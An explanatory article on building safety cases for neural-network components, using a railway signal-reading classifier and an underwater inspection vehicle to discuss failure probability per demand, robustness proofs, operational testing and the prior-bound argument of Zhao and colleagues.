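# Safety cases for deep learning components based on robustness verification and operational testing

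## What a safety case for a neural network has to show

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. Safety engineers in Europe have used safety cases for decades, and some regulators require them. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives British nuclear regulation as an example. Engineers first used safety cases for machinery and conventional software. A deep neural network's behaviour instead comes from numerical parameters, often millions of them, which training adjusts until the network gives the desired answers on a large set of examples. Engineers cannot tell from those parameters what the network will do with a new input. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks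 and colleagues, 2020) proposes building the safety case for such a component around a bound on how often it fails. Initial confidence in the bound comes from work done before deployment, such as proofs that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. Tests under real operating conditions then raise or lower that confidence.

Railway signals are a good example. On most lines, a driver reads the light beside the track and acts on it. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (Picard, Chapdelaine et al., 2020), by a team from the French railway SNCF, the electronics firm Thales and several other companies, describes a system that would read the signal in the driver's place. Its neural network receives one colour image from a camera on the train, with a box marking the signal equipment, and returns the state of the signal. The task is difficult because the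 network has to work in changeable weather and on very different lines, and the signal may be damaged or partly hidden. We will call this network the signal reader and assume for simplicity that it has only two possible answers, red and green.

Networks of this kind already run on real trains, under supervision. *Results of remotely monitored stabling and bringing a train to the station* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch regional train that ran between Hengelo and Enschede in ordinary traffic, at up to 125 km/h, while a driver watched from a control room in Utrecht. A neural network on board picked out signals in the camera images, and other software matched them to a digital map and proposed a reading. Because the recognition system was not high-integrity, a display asked the driver to confirm or correct doubtful readings, and the driver could override any reading.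 The remote drivers had difficulty judging the proposed readings, which the team attributes to the limits of the installed sensors. Without a driver to check the readings, the train would depend on the network, and someone would have to show that the network is right often enough.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, arguments and assumptions. A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Evidence is a record that a reader can inspect, such as a test log, a proof or a design document. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Arguments also rest on assumptions, which the author takes as given and has to justify separately. Here is a minimal example with invented numbers.

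| Box | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On this line, the signal reader misreads at most one image in 10,000. |
| Argument | The test images are a random sample of the images that trains on this line meet, so the failures in the sample indicate how many failures to expect in service. |
| Evidence | A log of 50,000 test images, none of them misread. |

A sceptical reader can ask whether the log is complete and whether someone checked the true state of every signal in it. But the weakest point is the argument's assumption that the sample resembles future images. If a camera crew took all 50,000 images in July, the log offers little support for a claim about December. In a full safety case, the top claim rests on sub-claims, which rest on further sub-claims, and every branch should end in evidence.

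The two main graphical notations for safety cases are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). GSN draws claims as "goals", arguments as "strategies" and evidence as "solutions", with separate symbols for context and assumptions. Its reference text is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which a working group of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) maintains. CAE keeps the plain names. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a short guide from Adelard, the company that developed the notation, makes the argument box optional where the intended readers will find the step obvious. For a neural network it is best to include the box, since few of the steps are obvious to anyone yet. Otherwise the choice of notation matters little. Zhao and colleagues used GSN for their 2020 framework, and several of the same researchers used CAE when they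 extended the work with Dong a year later.

The readers of a safety case matter more than its notation. They include the engineers who maintain the system, the company that will operate it, independent assessors and, in regulated industries, the authority that grants permission. For French railways that authority is the Établissement Public de Sécurité Ferroviaire (EPSF). Its *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a note on the conditions for authorising systems that contain machine learning, states that EPSF has no expertise in the field. A safety case for the signal reader therefore has to convince experts on railway accidents who may know very little about neural networks.

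The same note explains why the usual evidence is not enough for a neural network. With conventional software, an assessor can check that the rules are complete, that the programmers coded them correctly and that the machine executes them correctly. If all of that holds, the result will be as expected. A trained network can execute its rules perfectly and still give the wrong answer, because the answer also depends on parameter values that no human chose. Picard and colleagues similarly compare the role of data in machine learning to that of binary code in a classical system. So EPSF wants the applicant to show that the network was trained soundly and how accurate it is. It also insists that safety be demonstrated for the system as a whole. The accuracy of the signal reader is one input to that demonstration, alongside the brakes, the train protection system and anything else that could prevent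 a misread signal from causing a collision. The network's safety case therefore has to give the railway engineer an accuracy figure and good reason to believe it.

Some AI systems fit this scheme much less well. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) points out that safety cases in aviation and nuclear engineering assume clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, and that generative and agentic AI has none of these. The signal reader fits better because it has one narrow job and its parameters stay fixed after training, a restriction that Zhao and colleagues also adopt. Even so, nobody can write down in advance which arrangements of pixels amount to a red light.

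### How often the network fails

How engineers measure reliability depends on the kind of system. For systems that run continuously, such as flight control software, they count failures per hour. Other systems, such as the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear plant, act only when called upon, and each call is a *demand*. Zhao and colleagues treat an image classification network as this second kind of system, with each image as one demand. The *failure probability per demand* (pfd) is the chance that the component fails on the next demand drawn from real use. Dong and colleagues, who write specifically about classifiers, use the probability of misclassification per random input (pmi).

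Written out, with x standing for any possible image,

pfd = Σₓ 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] × Op(x)

Here N(x) is the network's answer and f(x) is the true state of the signal. The bracketed term equals 1 when the two differ and 0 when they agree. Op(x) is the probability that x is the next image to arrive, and the distribution Op is called the *operational profile*. The formula adds up the probabilities of all the images that the network gets wrong, so a misread image that no camera will ever take contributes nothing.

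Nobody can carry out this sum image by image, but grouping the images shows how it behaves. Suppose the signal reader meets three sorts of image, with these invented frequencies and error rates:

| Condition | Share of images | Misread within that share | Contribution to pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.000009 |
| Rain or dusk | 9% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.000009 |
| Signal partly hidden | 1% | 1 in 100 | 0.000100 |
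| All images | 100% | | 0.000118 |

The network fails on about 1.2 images in 10,000, and about 85 per cent of those failures come from one per cent of the images. On a line with more overgrown trees, where the signal is partly hidden in 3 per cent of images and clear daylight accounts for 88 per cent, the same network fails on about 3.2 images in 10,000. The probability of failure therefore depends on both the network and its operational profile. Accuracy measured on a test set applies to the railway only to the extent that the test images follow the railway's operational profile.

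The formula counts every wrong answer, which is stricter than safety requires. Reading a red signal as green can send a train into an occupied section of track, while reading green as red stops a train unnecessarily. An assessor who cares only about the dangerous error can set the bracketed term to 1 for that error alone, without changing the statistical reasoning.

In 2021 Siemens ran a student contest based on a minimal version of the problem. Each "image" was a point in a square, described by two coordinates and labelled red or green. Contestants had to train a classifier and give an upper bound on the probability that it would misclassify the next point. They also had to state every assumption behind the bound and justify it by plausibility, physics or a statistical test. Siemens suggested that an error rate of one in a thousand might be acceptable for some safety-related uses, but that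 safety-critical uses would need far lower rates. The difficulty lay in justifying the bound rather than in finding the pattern of red and green, which is often visible in two dimensions.

### Chance in the world and doubt in the assessor

Such a bound involves two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The first is the failure probability per demand. A fixed network always gives the same answer for the same image, so this probability measures the randomness in which image arrives next. Statisticians call this aleatory uncertainty, and Zhao and colleagues describe it as "uncertainty in the world". The second probability expresses the assessor's uncertainty about the failure probability itself, which is called epistemic uncertainty. For example, an assessor may be 95 per cent sure that the signal reader fails on at most one image in 10,000.

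In that statement, "one in 10,000" is the network's failure rate on its line, and "95 per cent" is the assessor's confidence in that figure. More testing can raise or lower the confidence but doesn't change the failure rate. Retraining the network or cutting back the trees does change the failure rate, and may well leave the assessor less sure of it than before. A safety case has to give both figures, because running trains is justified only if the failure rate is low enough and the assessor is confident enough that it is.

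The neural network on the Dutch train also computed a percentage score from each image, and the software discarded any reading that scored below a threshold, often 70 per cent. These scores can help separate doubtful readings from clear ones, but an assessor cannot treat 70 per cent as the chance that a reading is right without separate evidence that scores match error rates.

### What a robustness proof leaves open

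A change to an image's pixels that is too small for a person to see can change a neural network's answer. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. A network is *robust* around an image if its answer stays the same for all, or nearly all, images within a stated distance d of that image. A common measure of distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. *Robustness verification* means proving mathematically that no image in such a region changes the network's decision. Unlike a test, the proof covers every image in the region, including those that nobody has taken.

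A classifier can be robust and still be wrong. Dong and colleagues give the example of one that outputs "dog" for every image. Similarly, a railway signal reader that always answers "green" is perfectly robust, because no change to an image, however large, alters its answer, but a train relying on it would pass every red signal. A safety case therefore needs the stricter property of *astuteness*, which is robustness towards the correct label. To establish it, the assessor has to know the true state of the signal in the central image and justify that the state is the same in every other image in the region. The second requirement limits how large the region can be.

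Proving a network astute around chosen images does not give its probability of failure. Suppose engineers examine the regions around 10,000 images and prove 9,700 of them astute. The network's failure rate could be lower than 3 per cent, because each of the other 300 regions may contain only a few images that the network gets wrong, and those may never occur in service. The rate could also be higher, because the next image from the camera may fall outside all 10,000 regions. A photograph of the same signal taken a few metres further along the track will usually differ from the earlier one by far more than d. Zhao and colleagues accept robustness results as support for low-level claims, but judge them insufficient by themselves to justify a claim about the safety of the whole system.

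The distance used to measure changes to an image leaves another gap. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop Rajeev Alur organised for the US National Science Foundation, observes that research on attacks often limits the change to each image by a mathematical distance, while the changes that matter in practice come from rain, fog or people altering the scene. Fog on a lens shifts thousands of pixels at once, in a pattern that a bound on each pixel does not describe well. The report also notes that formal verification scales poorly to large systems and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, such as "the signal ahead is red", because these can seldom be written as formulas.

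### What a test count leaves open

*Operational testing* estimates the failure probability directly. The tester draws demands from the operational profile, runs the component on them and counts the failures. Because images appear in the test in the same proportions as in service, the observed failure rate is an unbiased estimate of the true one.

Testing provides weak evidence when failures are rare, and no one would consider deploying a component that failed often. A signal reader that misreads one image in 10,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of passing 1,000 independent tests without an error. One that is ten times worse still has a 37 per cent chance, so a clean record over 1,000 tests hardly distinguishes the two. Showing that a failure rate is ten times lower takes roughly ten times as many tests. Safety requirements in transport are strict. *Can we reconcile safety objectives with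 machine learning performances?* examined one railway example and one from the car industry, and found that the machine-learning models of the time fell far short of the safety objectives in both industries.

A correct answer on one image also gives the assessor little information about similar images. The network may classify a red signal correctly in one image and incorrectly in an almost identical one. If the images it gets wrong never occur in service, they add nothing to the failure probability and the assessor can ignore them. But they may occur once in 100,000 images, and a test of a few thousand will most likely contain none.

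A fair sample is also hard to obtain. The Dutch project went on to driverless running, with a safety driver on board. *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) reports 49 such runs between June and September 2025, totalling about 392 km and under ten hours of automatic operation, mostly in daylight and in dry or mildly wet weather. The runs served their purpose well, which was to find out whether the technology works on a real railway. But they would be a very unrepresentative sample of a year's traffic, with nothing from the winter and little from the night, and the team lists darkness and severe weather among the conditions still to be covered.

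The two kinds of evidence are worth combining because they have different gaps. A proof covers every image in a small region, but not how often the train will meet those images. Operational tests reflect how often images occur in real use, but each test covers only one image. To combine the evidence, the assessor needs the operational profile, which assigns a weight to each verified region, and a rule for updating confidence as test results come in.

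Engineers start from the accidents that the whole railway system must prevent, and derive from them the highest tolerable failure probability for the signal reader. They then estimate the operational profile, gather robustness evidence for the true labels, and combine the two into an initial degree of confidence that the failure probability is low enough. Operational tests then raise or lower that confidence. The engineers also have to check that the tests were independent enough to justify the weight they were given, and reopen the argument whenever the camera, the line or the network changes. Finally, someone who did not help build the case reviews it before the authority decides.

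## The argument structure proposed by Zhao and colleagues in 2020

Zhao and colleagues published their framework in July 2020 in the proceedings of SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety, reliability and security. Xingyu Zhao, Valentin Robu and David Flynn worked at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, and Michael Fisher and Xiaowei Huang at the University of Liverpool. Alec Banks and James Sharp worked at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of Britain's Ministry of Defence. Dstl partly funded the work through a project on measuring how thoroughly engineers have tested an AI system. The paper carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the ministry's views or policy, so it has no standing as a defence standard.

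Zhao and colleagues narrowed their subject to fit a 16-page paper. They left networks that keep learning in operation to future work, and their reliability measure, pfd, suits classifiers such as the signal reader. They meant the framework to supplement existing kinds of safety case, and they agreed with earlier critics that a credible case needs several kinds of evidence.

### From "sufficiently safe" to a bound on failures

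The argument's top goal is that the network is sufficiently safe. Because nobody can test this directly, Zhao and colleagues treat the network as sufficiently safe if it has every safety-related property that its application requires. To list these properties, they recommend Property Based Requirements, a method in which engineers write each requirement as a property of an object in the system, in either structured language or formal notation.

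They then develop one property, reliability, and group all the others under a single undeveloped goal. The table lists the goals in plain words.

| Goal | Support in the 2020 paper |
|---|---|
| The network is sufficiently safe | It has all the safety-related properties on the list |
| Its failure probability per demand is low enough | Initial confidence, updated with operational data |
| It has the other safety-related properties | Undeveloped |
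| The assumptions behind the statistical update hold | References to continuing research |
| The initial belief about the failure probability is justified | Evidence from development and verification |
| The assessor's confidence in the verification result is justified | Left as an open challenge |
| The conditions assumed during verification still hold in service | Monitoring during operation |

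The reliability goal includes a required bound, p_req, which is the largest failure probability that the wider system can tolerate from the network. Zhao and colleagues take p_req from the design of that system. They acknowledge a long dispute over whether probabilities make sense for conventional software, which does the same thing every time it receives the same input. They consider probabilities natural for machine learning because so much about the network's behaviour is uncertain to begin with.

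Among the undeveloped properties, interpretability gets the most attention. For a network whose answers each come with an explanation, Zhao and colleagues measure interpretability as the probability that the explanation for the next input agrees with the one a human would give. This has the same form as the formula for pfd, so an assessor could in principle verify that explanations stay stable around known inputs and then update on operational data. Fairness and privacy are described but not given a measure, though Zhao and colleagues believe the same method would work for both. Fairness requires, for example, that a lender's network not base its decisions on race or gender, and privacy requires that an outsider not be able to discover whether a particular record was in the training data. Privacy looks like a poor fit for the method, because whether a record leaks depends on the questions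 an attacker chooses, and an attacker has no reason to choose them in the proportions of normal use.

Fairness and privacy hardly arise for the signal reader, but robustness is a more important gap. Zhao and colleagues use robustness as evidence for reliability and also list it as a safety property in its own right, under the undeveloped goal. A low pfd does not establish that property. If vandals put stickers on a signal so that the network reads red as green, that image may be so rare in ordinary service that it adds almost nothing to the failure probability. A railway that worries about vandals therefore needs a separate argument for robustness.

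### Confidence before and after deployment

To support the reliability goal, the assessor first draws initial confidence from development and verification, then updates it with data from field tests or real operation. The update uses conservative Bayesian inference, which works from the least favourable prior distribution that fits the assessor's stated beliefs.

The rule affects what the first step has to deliver. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible value of pfd. Hardly anyone could justify one for a neural network. Conservative Bayesian inference accepts a single statement instead. Zhao and colleagues list four typical ones:

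- The average of the assessor's prior distribution for pfd is no worse than a stated value.
- The assessor is θ sure that pfd is at most ε.
- The assessor is θ sure that pfd is exactly zero.
- The network has at least a stated chance of passing n tests without a failure.

The second statement, Pr(pfd ≤ ε) = θ, is the one that robustness verification can support. We call ε the *prior bound* and θ the *prior confidence*. For example, an assessor who is 90 per cent sure that the signal reader misreads at most one image in 10,000 has ε = 0.0001 and θ = 0.9. The assessor does not have to say how the other 10 per cent of belief is spread over higher values of pfd.

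Zhao and colleagues compare the two steps to the way organisations already bring equipment into service. The builder claims that the system is good enough to deploy, independent assessors check the claim, and the operator then monitors performance. If the evidence falls short, the operator can accept the risk but restrict how the system works, and relax the restrictions as confidence grows. A railway might begin by using the signal reader in daylight and dry weather, with a driver confirming each reading. However, relaxing a restriction changes the operational profile, so a thousand hours of faultless daylight running give little reason to trust the network at night.

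### Three parts of the error

To connect development work with the failure probability, the paper splits that probability into parts. It also calls pfd by a machine-learning term, *generalisation error*. For a trained network N, the split is

pfd(N) = [pfd(N) − pfd(N\*)] + [pfd(N\*) − B] + B

N\* is the best network that engineers could obtain with the chosen architecture, which fixes details such as the number of layers. B is the error rate of the best classifier of any kind. The names of the three parts appear below, with the stage of development at which engineers deal with each part and an invented breakdown of the signal reader's failure probability of 0.000118.

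| Part | Meaning | Signal reader | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes error, B | Errors that no classifier could avoid | 0.000010 | Initiation and data collection |
| Approximation error | Extra errors due to the choice of architecture | 0.000030 | Model construction |
| Estimation error | Extra errors because training did not find the best parameters | 0.000078 | Model training |
| Total (pfd) | | 0.000118 | |

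The Bayes error arises when the input does not determine the answer. Suppose that in one image in 50,000 a branch hides the lamp so completely that red and green are equally likely. Any classifier will get half of these images wrong, an error rate of one in 100,000. Better training cannot lower this rate, but adding a second camera or cutting back the branch could, because either would change what the network sees. If B is higher than p_req, engineers should stop training and change the system.

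The paper's formula for generalisation error introduces a small inconsistency by giving every input exactly one true label. A classifier that always returned that label would then make no errors, and B would be zero. To allow for the hidden lamp, the formula needs the probability of each label given the image instead of a single true label. This simple change leaves the rest of the argument intact.

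A more serious limitation is that nobody can measure the parts separately. Engineers do not know N\*, and they usually cannot tell how well the best possible classifier would do. The equation also holds for every network, so it provides no evidence that pfd is low. It is useful mainly as a checklist of the kind of error each stage of development should reduce. Zhao and colleagues concede that how to quantify the effect of most development activities on the error remains an open problem, and they expect this to require expert judgement and records of similar networks. The exception is verification of the finished network, for which they work out an example.

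### Perfection, borrowed from conventional software

Zhao and colleagues describe the ultimate goal of development as reducing both the approximation error and the estimation error to zero. They call a network with zero error of both kinds "possibly perfect", a term from work on conventional software.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, illustrate the idea with the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant, where two systems can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that software this complex was free of faults. It was required to have a pfd no worse than one in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so an engineer might reasonably claim that its design has no faults. Littlewood and Rushby call a component perfect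 if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it operates. Since no assessor can be certain that a component is perfect, they assign a probability to its being so.

This gives a purpose to the many kinds of assurance work that never touch a running program. DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives for Level A, the most critical software, and 26 for Level D, the lowest level that has any. As Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) point out in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, meeting more objectives does not demonstrate a particular failure rate. They propose that it makes the assessor more confident that the software has no faults. If that confidence is p, and faulty software would fail with probability q on each demand, the chance of surviving n independent demands is

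p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.001, the chance of surviving 10,000 demands is almost exactly 0.9, and it never drops below 0.9 however large n becomes. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) calculate in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that, without the claim of perfection, an assessor who wants to be 90 per cent sure of no failure in 10,000 demands would have to demonstrate a pfd of at most one in 100,000.

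Zhao and colleagues say that Strigini and Povyakalo's paper inspired their argument. But the analogy between software and neural networks holds only in part. Strigini and Povyakalo expect development to produce fault-free products only when those products are inherently simple, and a network with millions of parameters is more like Sizewell's primary system than its hard-wired one. Proving a conventional program correct also requires a specification, and nobody can write one for images of red signals. Even a network with no approximation or estimation error would fail at the rate of the Bayes error.

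A single genuine failure also refutes a claim of perfection, because the probability that pfd is zero then becomes zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage for critical software, where engineers would normally withdraw the product after such a failure and look for the fault. Image classifiers nearly always make some mistakes in testing, so testing would usually refute the claim before deployment. Strigini and Povyakalo also describe a weaker claim, quasi-fault-freeness, where the assessor believes that pfd is very close to zero. Likewise, a few failures need not refute a prior bound ε greater than zero for a neural network.

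### From verified neighbourhoods to a prior bound

The paper's worked example derives such a bound from robustness proofs. Its inputs lie along a line, so one number describes each input completely. The engineers prove that the network gives the same answer for every input within a distance d of each of some known inputs. ε is the fraction of the line's length that lies outside these verified neighbourhoods.

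The paper gives no figures, so here are some. Let the line have length 1, and suppose the engineers have 48 inputs that the network labels correctly. With d = 0.01, each neighbourhood extends 0.01 to either side and is 0.02 long. If the neighbourhoods do not overlap, together they cover

48 × 0.02 = 0.96

The uncovered part has length 0.04. Under a uniform operational profile, every point on the line is equally likely to be the next input, so the next input falls outside the verified neighbourhoods with probability 0.04. Because the network is always right inside those neighbourhoods, it can fail only in the uncovered part, and therefore pfd ≤ 0.04.

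The calculation is conservative because it counts every unverified input as a failure. The network probably gives the right answer on most of these inputs, so the true pfd may be much lower. If the network is wrong only on a stretch of length 0.003, the pfd is 0.003.

The chance that the next input misses the verified neighbourhoods, ε, is an upper bound on the generalisation error. Zhao and colleagues state this correctly in the formula pfd ≤ ε, but the sentence before it says that the error "has a lower bound" equal to that chance. A lower bound would mean that the network fails on at least 4 per cent of inputs, which nothing in the example implies. They may have meant that the covered share, 0.96, is a lower bound on the network's accuracy.

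The example counts a neighbourhood as verified if the network is robust there, but the calculation requires astuteness. The figures above assume astuteness by starting from correctly labelled inputs.

On a line, the engineers could improve on the bound of 0.04 fairly easily. Fifty neighbourhoods laid end to end would cover the whole line, but the true label changes from red to green at some point, and a neighbourhood containing that point cannot have a single correct label. The engineers would therefore need smaller neighbourhoods close to the change. The railway might demand a bound of one in 10,000, in which case the uncovered stretch containing the change could be only 0.0001 long.

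### What the prior confidence has to cover

The assessor cannot simply assert that pfd ≤ 0.04, because the proof rests on assumptions that may be false. The paper expresses the remaining doubt as 1 − θ, so that the conclusion becomes

Pr(pfd ≤ 0.04) = θ

Zhao and colleagues name two doubts and refer readers elsewhere for a longer list. The verification tool is software and may contain an error that makes some of its proofs invalid. The true label may also change inside a neighbourhood, in which case a network that gives the same answer throughout is wrong for some inputs. The calculation could be wrong for other reasons too. Someone may have mislabelled one of the 48 inputs. The operational profile may not be uniform, and if real inputs cluster in the gaps, 4 per cent of the line could receive half of the demands. The network on the train may also differ from the verified one, for instance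 because engineers rounded its parameters to make it run faster.

Suppose the assessor assigns a probability of 2 per cent to a faulty tool, 4 per cent to a label problem, 3 per cent to a wrong profile and 1 per cent to a mismatch between the networks. The probability of at least one of these problems cannot exceed their sum, 10 per cent, so θ is at least 0.90. It could be higher, because pfd may be below 0.04 even if an assumption fails.

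The values of ε and θ also depend on each other. Suppose that each of the 48 neighbourhoods independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of containing only one true label. The chance that all 48 do is about 95 per cent. If the assessor instead allows for any two to fail this condition, the covered length falls to 46 × 0.02 = 0.92 and ε doubles to 0.08, but the chance that no more than two fail is about 99.998 per cent. This allowance does not help with a faulty tool, which could invalidate all the neighbourhoods at once.

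Zhao and colleagues leave open how to arrive at θ in a real case. They suggest using formal methods for eliciting expert judgement, and data on how often verification tools go wrong. They add that deciding how much confidence a claim deserves is a fundamental problem for every safety case. This is fair, but θ is an input to their calculation, and an assessor who cannot justify a value for it cannot complete the argument. In later work, Dong and colleagues described the prior knowledge that Bayesian methods require as "quite hard" to gather for machine learning.

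The framework includes a goal for checking some of the doubts during operation, by comparing the conditions the network encounters with those assumed in verification. This monitoring could reveal that the profile was wrong, for example, but it is unlikely to find an error in the verification tool.

### The same calculation for images

An image has many more dimensions than a line. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits often used to test image classifiers, is small by current standards. *Inference for Dispersion and Curvature of Random Objects* (2025) describes it as 70,000 greyscale images, 60,000 of them for training, each with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, every possible image is a point in a 784-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The cube's volume is 1, so under a uniform profile the probability of any region equals its volume.

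Assume that engineers have proved the network astute within a distance of 0.3 around all 60,000 training images, where distance means the largest change to any single pixel. This would be an extraordinary achievement. Each neighbourhood is a smaller cube with sides of 0.6, and its volume is 0.6 multiplied by itself 784 times. Together the neighbourhoods cover at most

60,000 × 0.6⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10⁻¹⁶⁹

of the pixel cube. The true figure is lower still, because neighbourhoods may overlap, and because most pixels in these images are black, so about half of each neighbourhood's range in those pixels lies below 0, where there are no images. The prior bound ε is 1 minus this number, which is 1 for every practical purpose. An assessor can be completely confident that pfd ≤ 1. It is true of any component, including one that is always wrong.

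The same 60,000 neighbourhoods would do much better in fewer dimensions:

| Dimensions | Largest share of the cube that 60,000 neighbourhoods can cover |
|---|---|
| 21 or fewer | No limit from this calculation |
| 22 | 79% |
| 30 | 1.3% |
| 50 | 0.00005% |
| 784 | About 10⁻¹⁶⁷ % |

Neither more images nor larger neighbourhoods would fix the calculation. Filling the pixel cube would take about 10¹⁷⁴ images. Covering even half of it with 60,000 neighbourhoods would require a distance of about 0.49. Dong and colleagues, who also used neighbourhoods of 0.3 for MNIST, estimated that the distance has to stay below 0.369 to keep the neighbourhoods of different digits separate. At 0.49, some of these neighbourhoods would overlap, and an image in the overlap would need two correct labels.

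Camera images are far larger. For a simulated underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues used colour images with 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 values and a distance of 0.06, so one neighbourhood covers about 10⁻¹⁸¹⁰⁰⁰ of the space of possible images.

Zhao and colleagues did not attempt this calculation. Their paper contains no case study of an actual network and lists case studies as future work. Its numerical results concern only the Bayesian update and use assumed values of ε and θ. The example on the line correctly shows how a proof could support a prior bound, but the method as stated gives no useful bound for image classifiers, the paper's main application.

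### Where real images lie

Much of the trouble comes from the uniform profile, which Zhao and colleagues adopted for illustration and said could be replaced. Drawing an image uniformly from the pixel cube means choosing each pixel's brightness independently at random, so the result looks like television static. *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) states that images that look like noise fill almost the whole of pixel space. A working camera on a train practically never produces such an image, so its operational profile puts nearly all of the probability into a region whose volume is close to zero.

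Real images occupy so little of the cube because their pixels do not vary independently. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) describes a set of 698 pictures of a sculpted face, each with 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels. Only the lighting and two aspects of the camera's position changed from picture to picture, so three numbers determine all 4,096 pixel values. Images of a railway signal vary in more ways, but many of these also change thousands of pixels together. For example, the signal grows larger and moves across the frame as the train approaches.

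The *intrinsic dimension* of a set of images is the number of variables needed to describe it. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated it in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. For MNIST they obtained values from 7 to 13, depending on how many neighbours they used. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 values per image, the estimates ranged from 26 to 43. They also checked the method on artificial images generated from ten variables, and the estimates were close to ten.

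These figures are rough. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) collects other results for MNIST, including one that suggests a dimension as low as 5. The 2025 survey applied eight methods to MNIST images of the digit 1. Six gave values between about 8 and 13, but one gave 85. Still, nearly all the estimates are far below 784.

The obvious repair is to measure the verified neighbourhoods by probability instead of volume:

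ε = 1 − (probability that the next image falls inside a verified neighbourhood)

This gives the same 0.04 as before on the line with a uniform profile. For images, it excludes static from the calculation, so ε no longer has to be close to 1 just because the pixel cube is enormous.

It may still be close to 1. The engineers have to cover the region where real images lie, and the number of neighbourhoods they need grows exponentially with that region's intrinsic dimension. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) derives this for a simple flat region, where the number of sample points depends exponentially on the region's own dimension, not on that of the surrounding space. If ten neighbourhoods were enough to span each direction, seven dimensions would require ten million neighbourhoods and thirteen would require ten trillion, compared with the 60,000 training images in MNIST.

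The way distance is measured makes it harder for new images to fall inside a verified neighbourhood. If someone writes a 7 with the stroke one pixel further to the left, some pixels change from black to white, a change of up to 1. A change of more than 0.3 in a single pixel puts the new image outside the old one's neighbourhood, even though the two sevens look the same to a person. An assessor can measure the effect by taking 1,000 new images from the operational profile and counting how many fall inside a verified neighbourhood. If only 10 do, ε is about 0.99. The check requires no labels and could save the engineers a lot of verification work that would not have produced a useful bound.

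Sensor noise complicates this further because it moves real images slightly off the low-dimensional region in every direction. The 2018 paper finds that neighbourhoods that cover the region cover a vanishing share of a layer around it as the number of extra dimensions grows. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) finds that even moderate gaps between the samples cause a large loss of coverage in that layer. Both results measure volume, though, and use ordinary straight-line distance. Faint noise that changes each pixel by at most 0.02 would not move a known image out of a neighbourhood of 0.3. The results are a reason not to replace the volume of the cube with that of a thinner region and treat it as a probability.

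A workable repair therefore needs an estimate of how probable different regions are, and a way to handle unverified regions. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, called the 2020 proposal an "initial idea" and developed it into a sum over small cells, each weighted by its probability in use. They compressed images into a few variables to make those probabilities easier to estimate, but noted that compression does not reduce the number of cells to evaluate for robustness, because robustness concerns changes to the original pixels.

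## Setting the failure rate the component must meet

Zhao and colleagues left the value of the required bound, p_req, to the design of the wider system. Dong and colleagues later described how engineers could derive it by tracing how a misclassification could lead to harm and finding the highest misclassification rate that still keeps the risk tolerable. They tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines, power cables and similar equipment.

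### From a misclassified asset to a fault tree

The vehicle follows a planned route, uses a neural network to recognise objects, and then docks itself. Dong and colleagues first listed what asset owners, inspection companies and regulators would want from a mission. The vehicle should find every key asset, avoid collisions, keep a minimum distance from each asset it recognises, and dock safely.

They then used a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, to look for ways a mission could go wrong. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) explains the method. A team of specialists divides the system into parts and lists the attributes of each part, such as the data that flows out of it. The team then combines every attribute with guide words such as "no", "less" or "early". Each combination describes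 a possible deviation, and the team asks what could cause it, what would follow from it and how to prevent it.

One entry for the underwater vehicle concerns the data that passes from object detection to path planning:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attribute and guide word | Data value, wrong value |
| Cause | Misclassification |
| Consequences | Erratic navigation, unsafe distance to assets, collision, failed inspection |
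| Mitigations | Acoustic guidance; keeping the maximum safe distance when uncertain; a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects |

Qi and colleagues, who worked on the same vehicle, wrote the last mitigation as a classifier reliability greater than "X". A hazard study can establish that the classifier needs a reliability requirement, but not what the value of "X" should be. Qi and colleagues also applied guide words to how engineers develop the network, where "less" can mean too little training data. Mitigations may create new properties to protect, so the team repeats the study until it finds no new ones.

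A single deviation can have several causes and several consequences, so it is hard to turn the table directly into a calculation. Dong and colleagues link each cause to each consequence by a chain of events. One chain leads from a misclassified asset, through three intermediate events, to the loss of a safe distance. For example, a vehicle that mistakes a gas tank for a floating ball may plan a path too close to the tank.

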